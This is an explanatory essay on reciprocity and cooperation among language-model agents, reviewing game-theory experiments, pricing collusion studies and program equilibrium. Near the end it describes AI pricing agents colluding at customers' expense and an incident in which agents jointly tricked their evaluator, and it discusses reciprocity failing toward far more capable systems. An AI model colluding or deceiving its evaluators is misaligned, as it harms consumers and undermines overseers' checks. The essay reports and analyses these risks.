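In the third row, Bob recognises that Alice may have been retaliating, so he restores cooperation where a tit-for-tat player would refuse again. His behaviour is less attractive in the fourth row, where he concludes that Alice is probably an unconditional altruist and takes advantage of her. He does so because he cares only about those who care about others on the same terms as he does, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call parochial.

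To interpret Alice's refusal, Bob has to estimate what she believed about him, and her belief depends on what she thought he believed about her. The researchers avoid an endless series of beliefs by calculating once what anyone would conclude from the events both players saw.

Because the Bayesian Reciprocator considers payoffs instead of moves labelled "cooperate" and "defect", it can play games it has never seen. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested it in evolving populations where each interaction involved two or three players and a new set of options, costs and benefits. When 2.5 per cent of actions went wrong, Bayesian Reciprocators became the most common type if the same players interacted at least three times. With nine interactions, they outcompeted selfish players as long as fewer than about 30 per cent of actions went wrong.

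The same agent also cooperated through reputation when players never met twice but could watch each other. In this setting it was more sensitive to mistakes about what others had done. If players misperceived 7.5 per cent or more of the actions, selfish players took over, because observers then unknowingly disagreed about who deserved help.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Bayesian Reciprocator competed with tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift, an extortioner and several others. It was the most common strategy under nearly all the conditions tested, and it sustained cooperation at two to three times the error rates at which the simpler strategies broke down. Tit-for-tat was a weak rival, since even without the Bayesian Reciprocator, the leading cooperative strategy was win-stay lose-shift when players moved at the same time and one called Forgiver when they took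 turns.

The Bayesian Reciprocator had an advantage in the comparison because its initial beliefs included every type of player in the competition. The selfish players in the simulations were also short-sighted, choosing whatever earned the most in the current interaction. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues claim that nobody can imitate a Bayesian Reciprocator without becoming one, but a selfish player who planned ahead could behave exactly like one until a single betrayal would earn more than the rest of the relationship.

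## How language-model agents behave in repeated dilemmas

Developers don't normally train language models to reciprocate, but the models learn from text written by people who reciprocate. A language-model agent (a model that chooses actions over several steps) might therefore learn people's conditional cooperation, along with their selfishness and game theory. Researchers test this by describing a game in a prompt, asking the model for a move, then adding the result to the prompt and asking for the next move.

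### Tournaments against classic strategies

Elif Akata and colleagues' *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025) is an early study of this kind. According to Tonini and Galke's *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), it and similar work show that models can be quick to punish defection and slow to forgive it, while still cooperating more than people do.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) put small models from 2023 to 2025 into evolving populations with ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat, grim and win-stay lose-shift. Most tournaments began with two copies of each of 12 players and lasted five phases. In each phase, everyone played everyone else, and players who scored well above average gained copies. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt stated a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance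 that the game would end after each round, so the continuation probability w was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25.

With these payoffs, tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself only if w is at least two thirds. Selfish players therefore have a reason to reciprocate when w is 0.9 or 0.75, but not when it is 0.25. The table shows cooperation rates for two of the models, in per cent.

| | w = 0.9 | w = 0.75 | w = 0.25 |
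|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google)** | 85 | 77 | 2 |
| **GPT-4o mini (OpenAI)** | 88 | 87 | 96 |

Gemini cooperated less when games were likely to be shorter. Experienced human players do the same, though their decline is less extreme. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when games were likely to be shortest, which is when it had the least reason to. In the tournament with the shortest games, Gemini grew from two copies to 16 of the 24 players, and GPT-4o mini had no copies left by the third phase.

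The models wrote a short explanation before each move. In a sample of these explanations from all the tournaments, some of which used older models, Google's models mentioned the length of the game 95 per cent of the time and OpenAI's 76 per cent. GPT-4o mini sometimes wrote that the game would probably end at once, then cooperated anyway to build trust.

Another tournament included Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. After cooperating with a partner that defected, Claude cooperated again in the next round 63 per cent of the time, GPT-4o mini 47 per cent and Gemini 9 per cent. Given these rates and the models' responses to mutual defection, a permanent defector would average about 3.1 points a round against Claude, 1.9 against GPT-4o mini and 1.6 against Gemini. Mutual cooperation brings 3 points a round, so permanent defection would score higher only against Claude, the most forgiving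 of the three.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the populations were so small that many differences in score had no effect on the number of copies. A player with two copies had to score about 12 per cent above average to gain a third copy, or 13 per cent below average to lose one. In the tournament with these newer models and a w of 0.75, no player's number of copies changed. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe this as a stable equilibrium, but rounding could easily have produced it.

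### Agreement about competition, disagreement about cooperation

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds, a number given in the prompt. The models behaved similarly in auctions and in games where players gain by matching each other's choices. But in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

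Newer models were not consistently more or less cooperative. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 39 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6 for GPT-5 Mini, while the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 29 for Gemini 2.5 and 57 for Gemini 3. Affonso concludes that a model's developer is the best predictor of how much it cooperates. That fits Anthropic's four larger models, which all cooperated between 69 and 72 per cent of the time, but rates varied greatly among OpenAI's models and among Google's.

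Overall rates can also mislead, because they depend on the opponents. Over ten rounds, a tit-for-tat player cooperates every time with an unconditional cooperator and only once with a permanent defector. Affonso's larger models played only against fixed strategies, whereas the smaller ones also played each other. How often a model cooperated after each of its partner's moves is more informative:

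| | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B (Meta)** | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.1 were clearly conditional cooperators. GPT-5 Nano defected almost regardless of what its partner did, so hostile opponents can't explain its low overall cooperation rate. Llama cooperated slightly more with partners who had just defected, which no standard theory of reciprocity predicts.

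Affonso compares the Gemini 3 models to grim because they hardly ever cooperated right after a defection, but tit-for-tat never does either. The two strategies differ in what they do once the partner cooperates again, and the percentages in the table don't measure that separately.

Models that had otherwise behaved alike differed in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth round, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people in such experiments. Its cooperation rate had started at nearly 100 per cent, and some of the decline was probably retaliation against hostile opponents. Affonso suggests that Claude may treat cooperation as worthwhile in itself, but accepts that it may not have applied backward induction. The larger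 models played each game only once against each opponent, so their individual figures are imprecise.

### Strategies that models write

Models can also write a complete strategy in advance instead of choosing one move at a time. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used this method with four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, following Willis and colleagues, who introduced it. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in ordinary language, then turned them into programs.

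The programs played games of 1,000 rounds with the usual payoffs. Their scores determined which agents reproduced in a simulated population of 12. Each simulation began with four agents of each attitude and ran until one attitude had taken over. If all strategies were equally good, each attitude would win a third of the time. The table shows how often the aggressive agents won.

| | Ordinary prompt | Disguised prompt | Ordinary prompt with noise |
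|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 2% | 5% | 24% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 2% | 24% | 20% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 14% | 19% | 31% |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 2% | 12% | 14% |

The disguised prompt described the dilemma as a practical situation, such as a trade negotiation, without using game theory terms. With noise, each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed. Noise made aggression more successful for all four models, as one would expect if their cooperative strategies relied on retaliation. With noise and the ordinary prompt, when eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, aggression won between 52 and 63 per cent of the time, close to the 67 per cent expected by chance.

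These figures measure which strategies succeed, not which ones a model would choose. The researcher asked for equal numbers of strategies for each attitude, so a model can appear cooperative because its aggressive strategies are ineffective.

A companion study, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), tested the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. GPT-5.4 Mini turned all their strategies into programs so that differences in coding skill would not affect the comparison. With the ordinary prompt and no noise, aggression won 9 per cent of the time for DeepSeek and 1 per cent for Qwen. Qwen's aggressive strategies almost never cooperated, so the other strategies retaliated, and the aggressive ones earned only 43 per cent as much as the cooperative ones. Qwen's lower figure therefore shows that its aggressive strategies were too crude to spread, and is not evidence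 that Qwen is kinder than DeepSeek.

Aggressive strategies won 5 per cent of the time on average for both the Chinese models and the four Western ones, so the laboratories within each group differed more than the two groups did. Cooperative strategies were the most frequent winners in six of the 12 combinations of Chinese model and prompt. But that count rose to nine when a different model did some of the conversion, so it is weak evidence about whether Chinese models are less cooperative.

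### The size of the payoffs and the wording of the prompt

Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number shouldn't affect a player who cares only about payoffs, because the thresholds for w are ratios of payoff differences and stay the same. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this in 10,000 ten-round games, each between two copies of the same model. The prompt described a criminal interrogation with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, and the researchers multiplied these by ten numbers between 0.01 and 1,000.

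| | Lowest cooperation at any scale | Highest cooperation at any scale |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 37% | 45% |
| **Qwen3 235B** | 40% | 49% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 68% | 87% |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 44% | 68% |
| **Grok 4.20 (xAI)** | 27% | 91% |

Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were larger. The effect also depended on whether the prompt was in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese or Arabic. Each model's behavior varied about twice as much in its most sensitive language as in its least sensitive one.

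Each prompt also contained a line such as "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish. Claude and Gemini responded to larger penalties in the expected direction, but Qwen and Grok cooperated more under the selfish instruction at every scale. For Qwen, the difference averaged at least 68 percentage points, whether the penalties were small or large.

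Han and colleagues leave the cause open, but the models may have treated the penalties as rewards. Read that way, cooperation would earn 10 points against a defector and 2 against a cooperator, while defection would earn 6 and 0. A selfish player would then cooperate, while a player who wanted the highest total for both would defect, because mutual defection would earn 6 each. The Chinese and Arabic prompts made this mistake easy because they combined a list of penalties with an instruction to maximise reward. Confusion may therefore distort experiments on models much as it distorts public goods experiments on people.

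### Contributing whatever the risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a group dilemma in which it is easier to tell whether a contribution makes sense. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, which must reach 120 units by the end. If it falls short, there is a known probability that a disaster destroys everyone's remaining units.

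If everyone contributes a fair share of 20 units, everyone keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps an average of 36 units when the risk is 10 per cent, but only 4 when it is 90 per cent. The group therefore does best by contributing nothing when the risk is below 50 per cent and reaching the target when it is above.

Four of the five models contributed about the same amount at every positive risk, but in the original experiment with people, groups reached the target half the time when the risk was 90 per cent and never when it was 10 per cent. Strong risk aversion could explain why a model contributes at a low risk, but not why it contributes at zero risk, when a contribution protects nobody. The table shows the average total contribution at zero risk, with the ordinary prompt and with one saying that only the model's own payoff mattered.

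| | Ordinary prompt | Own payoff is all that matters |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 0.3 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 36.7 |

The clearer goal reduced pointless contributions in most models, but only GPT-5.6 Luna adjusted properly to the level of risk, giving 7.7 units when the risk was 10 per cent and 20.1 when it was 90 per cent. Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the others' behaviour. With the ordinary prompt, Claude, Gemini and GPT usually identified which choice had the higher average payoff when the researchers asked, but then contributed the same amount anyway.

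The models responded to their partners, but often badly. When five programmed partners never contributed, Qwen and Grok each wasted more than 11 units on average after it had become certain that the group would miss the target. Qwen also tended to contribute 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

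A model that stops contributing at the end can also spread at the group's expense, because the agent that contributes least keeps the most within its group. Huynh and colleagues simulated populations in which agents copied more successful ones. In a population of six, Qwen became the most common model and groups failed more often. In a population of 30, where agents played in many different groups, Gemini's strategy of contributing exactly its fair share did best when the risk was moderate or high. Small populations likewise favour rival strategies in the prisoner's dilemma.

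### Whether reasoning makes models free-ride

David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, can free-ride more in public goods games. If this held generally, improving agents' reasoning could by itself make them less cooperative.

Later results don't show a consistent effect of extended reasoning on cooperation. Affonso's study included two models with and without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39 or 40 per cent of the time either way, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without extended reasoning and 26.5 per cent with it. These comparisons used the prisoner's dilemma, so they don't directly contradict the result for public goods.

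In the collective-risk game, Qwen3-235B was the model that regularly stopped contributing in the last round, and it was a version without a reasoning mode. A GPT-5.6 Luna agent also free-rode, contributing about half its fair share when grouped with five Grok agents that gave far more than necessary. Newer models can therefore free-ride, but these studies don't show that reasoning causes it.

### How closely models resemble people

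*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds for payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. People cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent with changing partners, as expected if people rely on reciprocity.

Most of the models didn't show this drop. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round under both conditions, Gemma's cooperation fell only from 93 to 88 per cent, and Phi's rose from 28 to 50 per cent. This is weak evidence, because the figures appear to come from a single game per model and condition, and the models are much smaller than the ones people use as agents. But it fits the collective-risk results, in which larger models also kept contributing when the reason to contribute had gone.

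Models seem to have inherited part of human reciprocity. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and the Gemini 3 models answered cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, which is the most common human pattern. Most people also change strategy when the stakes or the likely length of a game change in ways that matter, but several models ignored such changes and responded strongly to an irrelevant change of units.

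### Messages, lessons and teams

If default behaviour varies this much, a designer might change the conditions instead. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, let agents send one another a single word before choosing. Four open models played the stag hunt, in which everyone does best if all cooperate but a player who doubts the others should play safe. Cooperation rose from 0 per cent without the message to 96.7 per cent with it.

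Messages work well in the stag hunt because a player who expects others to cooperate has no reason to defect. In a prisoner's dilemma or public goods game, that temptation remains. Madmoun and Lahlou also tested messages in a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish each other:

| | Contributions without messages | Contributions with messages | Average payoff without messages | Average payoff with messages |
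|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pot multiplied by 1.6** | 48% | 71% | 184.4 | 127.5 |
| **Pot multiplied by 4** | 55% | 100% | 457.9 | 480.0 |

With the smaller multiplier, agents contributed more but earned less, which Madmoun and Lahlou attribute to exploitation and punishment of those who had promised to cooperate. With the larger multiplier, 4, messages brought full cooperation, but each of the four players gets back everything they contribute, so there is no dilemma. The experiment therefore shows that messages help agents coordinate, but gives little reason to think that messages overcome a conflict of interest.

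Written lessons from past games can make agents less cooperative. In another condition, agents first played several short games. Before the longer final game, they read lessons that Claude Opus 4.1 had written from the short ones. These agents earned 153.6 on average, compared with 211.7 for agents that had played no earlier games. Many concluded from the short games that betrayal was inevitable and defected at once in the final game. When the researchers replaced the lessons with neutral advice, average earnings rose to 251.1, so the lessons lowered earnings, not the earlier games themselves.

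Tonini and Galke tested whether rivalry between teams makes language models more cooperative. Efferson and colleagues had found in simulations that repetition and group competition together can increase cooperation by more than the sum of their separate effects. Tonini and Galke had six copies of a model play in three conditions: repeated games without teams, games only against members of a rival team, and repeated games with both teammates and rivals. Qwen3 14b and Phi4 reasoning cooperated most in the combined condition, but Cogito 14b did not.

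The prompts could explain the result more simply than the evolutionary theory does. Agents were prompted to maximise their own score in the condition without teams, their team's score in the condition with rivals only, and both scores in the combined condition. Two teammates earn their team 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. An agent trying to maximise its team's score therefore has no dilemma when it plays a teammate, and only the combined condition had both a team goal and games between teammates. The agents also didn't evolve, so the experiment can't show that selection would produce the same result. Huynh and colleagues cite a closer test from 2026 by Luis Celiktemel and colleagues, in which the agents' prompts evolved. The prompts collapsed into defection under selection between individuals but remained cooperative under selection between groups.

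Reputation may also sustain cooperation, though the results again vary by model. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had models play a donation game in which partners changed and models could learn how a partner had treated others. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Repeated play seems to support less cooperation when agents differ, according to evidence cited by Huynh and colleagues.

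### Whether play in a game predicts conduct in real tasks

Language models have read about the prisoner's dilemma, which leads to a general objection to these experiments:

1. The text that models learn from contains many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat.
2. A model that recognises the game may repeat what those discussions recommend.
3. Real tasks, such as negotiating with a supplier, rarely look like the game.
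4. So a model's play in the game may not predict what it does in real tasks.

Payne and Alloui-Cros respond to the second step by arguing that memory would be of limited use in their tournaments, because no text gives the winning strategy for an unfamiliar mixture of opponents and an uncertain ending. But textbooks state the general principle that a short future favours defection, which Gemini could have recalled. Its success at low w therefore doesn't show whether it was reasoning or recalling that principle.

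Researchers often try to keep models from recognizing the game by giving the moves neutral names, such as J and F, but this is a weak disguise because the payoffs are still 5, 3, 1 and 0. Zúñiga Bolívar disguised the game better by presenting it as trade negotiations, which made aggression more successful for all four Western models. Cooperative strategies still won more often than aggressive or neutral ones, so the advantage of cooperation did not depend entirely on an openly game-theoretic prompt. Apart from making the game harder to recognize, the disguise could also have changed the results by, for example, leading models to write subtler aggressive strategies.

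Recall of known strategies explains little of what models do. Every model's training data presumably included descriptions of tit-for-tat, yet cooperation rates range from almost nothing to over 70 per cent. Han and colleagues found that play in most games matched no textbook strategy exactly, and that 95 per cent of the games classed as closest to tit-for-tat departed from it at least once. In the collective-risk game, models that could identify the choice with the higher payoff often didn't make it.

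Although this evidence weakens the objection's second step, it strengthens the conclusion. If Grok's cooperation rate can change by more than 60 percentage points when only the units change, moving from a game to a real negotiation could change it at least as much. Affonso's results suggest that a model's behaviour only partly carries over from one game to another. GPT-5 Nano, which almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, also showed the least trust in its partners in investment games. But a model's cooperation rate did not predict how large a share it demanded when bargaining.

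## What reciprocity offers a designer of cooperative agents, and what it does not

A designer can't assume that a language model will cooperate in a real negotiation because it cooperated in a game. But a designer can often control the setting, such as which records agents keep and whether they can change their names. Reciprocity gives a selfish agent a reason to cooperate only in some settings, and the donation game shows which. Suppose that helping takes c from an agent, that its partner's help is worth b to it, and that another round follows with probability w. Let q be the amount by which helping now raises the chance that the partner helps in the next round. If the partner responds only to the agent's last move, helping pays when

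w × q × b > c.

Against tit-for-tat, q is 1, so the condition reduces to the familiar w > c/b. Anything that keeps the partner from noticing, remembering or responding to the agent's move lowers q.

### What each piece of advice depends on

Axelrod's advice to be nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear suits players who keep their identity, can see who did what, expect to meet again and can respond. His tournament rules guaranteed most of this, since no program could leave a match or return under another name. Agents outside a tournament may not have these guarantees.

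| Advice | What must hold | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Be nice** | Enough strangers return help, and they can't keep coming back under new names | Each stranger takes one favour and disappears |
| **Retaliate** | The agent knows who defected and will meet them again, and they can change | The penalty falls on the wrong party, or on a program that can't learn from it |
| **Forgive** | Most defections are mistakes, and the remaining refusals still deter deliberate ones | Partners learn how often they can defect for free |
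| **Be clear** | Partners can work out the rule and adapt to it | Partners ignore the rule or find a gap in it |

Niceness is easy to exploit when programs can change names without penalty. Suppose a partner helps every newcomer, and each act of help gives the recipient 3 points and takes 1 from the helper. A program that defects and takes a new name each round earns 3 points a round, while one that keeps its name and cooperates earns 2. Deducting more than 1 point for each new name would remove the advantage. The partner could instead require newcomers to help first. A renaming program would then have to lose 1 point before it could gain 3, and it would do better to keep its name and cooperate whenever w is above one third. But honest newcomers would also have to give up that first point, and two newcomers who each waited for the other to help first would never cooperate.

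Resetting an agent erases the history that reciprocity depends on. Language models keep no memory between calls unless someone supplies it. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) therefore gave its pricing agents the last 100 rounds of prices and their own notes in every prompt. If a partner's record is missing in half of all rounds, and the partner treats the agent as new in those rounds, q falls to 0.5. With w at 0.9, the agent then gains from helping only if the partner's help is worth more than 2.2 times what the agent gives up to help, instead of 1.1 times.

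Fish and colleagues could also return a run to any earlier round, change an agent's notes and let it continue. A company that obtained a copy of a rival's negotiating agent could use the same method to try one lie after another until one worked. The copies might retaliate, but only in trial runs that the company would throw away.

Copying an agent makes it unclear whom to punish. Suppose an operator runs 100 copies of an agent. If partners treat each copy as a separate individual, each can defect once before anyone refuses to cooperate with it. If partners treat all the copies as one agent, and each copy makes a mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, there is a 63 per cent chance in any round that at least one mistake will count against all 100. It would be better to record how often each operator's copies defect. Keeping records by model name would work poorly, because competing companies may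 use the same model.

Even with perfect records, retaliation can't make a partner cooperate if that partner doesn't respond to losses. A program that always defects will keep defecting until its developer changes it. Tit-for-tat still protects the agent against such a program, because refusing to help saves the agent c in every round.

### When one side has little to offer

Reciprocity also depends on how much the partner's help is worth. With a cost of 1 and a partner that plays tit-for-tat, the condition becomes stricter as the partner's help loses value:

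| Value of the partner's help | w must exceed | Expected rounds must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| **1.2** | 0.83 | 6 |
| **0.9** | Impossible | No number is enough |

In the last case, the agent loses 0.1 in every round of mutual cooperation, so playing more rounds adds to its losses. An agent whose help is worth less to the other side can also forgive less. With w at 0.9, it can overlook up to 63 per cent of defections when its help is worth 3, but only about 7 per cent when its help is worth 1.2.

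Reciprocity can give one side a reason to cooperate and the other none. Suppose a highly capable system can do something worth 100 to a person, the person can do something worth 0.9 to the system, and each gives up 1 by helping. The person has a reason to reciprocate if w is above 0.01, but a selfish system has none at any w. The same is true if the person's help is worth 3 but the system can get 2.1 from another source for nothing, because it then loses only 0.9 when the person refuses.

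The person might be able to offer more. Two jobs worth 0.9 each would give the system 1.8 in return for 1, and it would gain from the exchange once w exceeded 0.56. For a similar reason, rich countries trade with poorer ones that are less productive at everything. But if each job were worth only 0.09, the person would have to do at least 12 of them for every favour. Offering more also works only if the system can't simply take what it wants.

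Hendrycks expected reciprocity to protect people only while they had something to offer. The condition is stricter in the donation game, because what people offer must be worth more to an AI system than what it gives up by cooperating. Reciprocity is therefore a reasonable basis for cooperation between agents of similar power, but a poor one between people and far more capable systems. Even if a system's motives did not change, reciprocity could stop working once the system no longer needed much from people. People could make their cooperation more valuable by controlling something the system needs, such as computing power, but this would protect them only as long as they kept that control.

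### Retaliating on a principal's behalf

In the models, a player who retaliates bears the consequences, but an artificial agent usually acts for a principal, so other people may bear them instead. Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent cancels an order because the supplier delivered late, even though a storm might have caused the delay. The supplier loses a sale, the manufacturer may run out of parts, and its customers may have to wait.

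Automation also speeds up feuds. If 1 per cent of moves go wrong, two tit-for-tat players can expect their first mistake after about 50 rounds. Fifty rounds take about seven weeks at one round a day but less than a minute at one round a second, so a feud could be well under way before either principal noticed.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, point out that an agent with access to someone's finances shouldn't give money away without permission. It shouldn't start conflicts without permission either. A principal can reasonably authorise an agent to withhold what the principal is free to withhold, such as discounts or future orders. It can't authorise the agent to disable a supplier's website, because it has no right to do that itself. The principal also remains responsible for what the agent does. Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of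 Justice, told a 2026 conference on competition law that blaming the model does not count as compliance.

Limited retaliation is often enough to deter defection. When help is worth 3 to the recipient and takes 1 from the helper, a single refusal is enough if w is above one third. A designer could therefore allow an agent one refusal for each defection and require the principal's approval for any further retaliation. The agent should also not retaliate against a refusal that its own mistake provoked, as in contrite tit-for-tat, so that one mistake doesn't lead to a long exchange of refusals.

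The agent could also give the other side a round to explain or make amends. This delays the penalty, so deterrence requires w² × b to exceed c. With w at 0.9 and c at 1, w² × b is 2.43 when help is worth 3, well above c. When help is worth 1.2, it is only 0.97, and the delay makes defection the better choice. An agent can therefore use such safeguards most safely in relationships that both sides value highly.

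### Cooperation at other people's expense

Reciprocity can sustain cooperation between agents and still harm others. Tit-for-tat responds only to its partner's moves, so it does nothing to protect people outside the game. For example, two sellers who keep prices high by punishing each other's price cuts are cooperating at their customers' expense.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple programs can learn to collude. Pairs of Q-learning programs sold competing products, each choosing from 15 prices and remembering only the two prices from the previous round. They had no instructions to collude and no way to communicate. After learning for hundreds of thousands of rounds, they earned on average about 85 per cent of the extra profit a monopolist would make.

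The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in the next round, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. This retaliation made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases, although it reduced the total profit of the program that cut first by only about 3 or 4 per cent. None learned grim, which would have trapped them in a price war whenever one experimented.

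The programs colluded less when the conditions for reciprocity were missing. When they gave little weight to later profits, their extra profit fell to 16 per cent of a monopolist's, and most of that could have come from rounding in the list of allowed prices. Programs without memory also priced almost competitively.

Language models don't need the long training that made such learners seem unlikely to be a practical threat. Fish and colleagues told pairs of GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit over 300 rounds, and the agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. Prices were higher when the prompt stressed profit than when it mentioned that lower prices usually sell more. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. A 2026 revision of the paper includes similar results for GPT-5.2.

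Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used agents based on DeepSeek-R1 to test which differences between sellers weaken collusion. They made agents patient or short-sighted by prompting them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| **Two patient agents** | 22% |
| **One patient, one short-sighted** | 10% |
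| **One with more market data than the other** | 7% |
| **One larger and one smaller model, both patient** | 21% |
| **Three patient agents** | 36% |
| **Five patient agents** | 3% |

These results suggest that regulators could weaken collusion by removing the conditions for reciprocity, for example by limiting sellers' access to each other's past prices. But combining models of different sizes hardly lowered prices, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Groups of three sellers also charged higher prices than pairs did.

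The information a company gives a pricing model, and how often the model revises its pricing, may matter as much as the model itself, and an inspection of only the prompt and the model would miss them. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical products, where competition should push prices down almost to cost. Agents that saw the full price history and set a new price every round could keep prices high against agents of the same kind. Agents that saw summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing only every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices.

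However, high prices don't prove that sellers are punishing each other. In the same study, two copies of a simple learning algorithm called UCB kept prices near the maximum, although each learned only from its own profits. The response to the forced price cut in Calvano and colleagues' experiment is therefore stronger evidence of retaliation than high prices alone.

Collusion could also undermine methods that use one AI system to check another. If each system would gain by reporting the other's misbehaviour, but both do better when neither reports than when both do, then staying silent is mutual cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) cites reports on the Hugging Face incident by OpenAI and by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In that incident, agents worked together to trick their evaluator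 even when this seemed to go against their individual interests.

### Concern for others

A designer could instead make an agent care about its partner. If the agent values each point the partner gains as a fraction v of a point of its own, it helps whenever v times the partner's benefit exceeds c, even if the partner can never repay it. This is Hamilton's rule with v in place of relatedness. In the unequal example, where reciprocity fails at any w, help worth 100 to the person takes 1 from the system, so the system would help if v were just above 0.01.

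But an agent with unconditional concern is easy to exploit. Selfish programs did this to programs trained on the players' total reward. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, adds that the designer of an open marketplace can't assume that every agent has the same concern, or that the concern will last under strong pressure to earn more. Concern can also conflict with an agent's duty to its principal. An agent that valued the other side's money as much as its principal's would negotiate poorly on the principal's behalf.

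Whom the agent cares about also matters. A pricing agent that cared about its rival but not about customers would have an extra reason to keep prices high. An agent that cared about everyone affected would have a reason not to collude, but it would have to estimate how its actions affect people it never deals with.

### Contracts and commitments

Contracts can make cooperation worthwhile in a single round. If a player who defects in the donation game must give the other player 2 points, defecting saves 1 point but loses 2. In the CoopEval experiments, six language models played the same games under different rules. On a scale from 0 (universal defection) to 1 (full cooperation), the models averaged 0.80 with contracts, 0.59 with repetition and 0.07 with neither. Tewolde cautions that other versions of these arrangements might rank differently.

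A contract works even if the parties will never deal with each other again, but someone must be able to establish who defected and collect the payment. Contracts also allow unequal parties to trade, since the person in the example could pay the system for help worth 100. But if the system were powerful enough to ignore courts, the person could not make it keep its side of the contract.

Delegating a decision to a program can also be a commitment, because the owner chooses in advance how the program will act. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment in which groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when people delegated their choices to artificial agents. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents.

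### Agents that read each other's code

Agents that can read each other's code can make commitments without a court to enforce them. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which players submit programs that read one another before acting, and no player can do better by submitting a different program. His CliqueBot cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate even in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, and if a player replaced one with a different program, the other would defect. But two copies that differed only in the name of one variable would also defect against each other.

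DupocBot, which Critch and colleagues analysed in 2022, avoids this weakness. It searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate, and defects if it finds none. As long as its logic proves only true statements, it never cooperates with a defector. Two DupocBots seem to face a circular problem, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

The two programs nevertheless cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs. It follows from their code that if a short enough proof that they both cooperate exists, they will find it and cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, says that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. Using a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, each program can prove that the other will cooperate.

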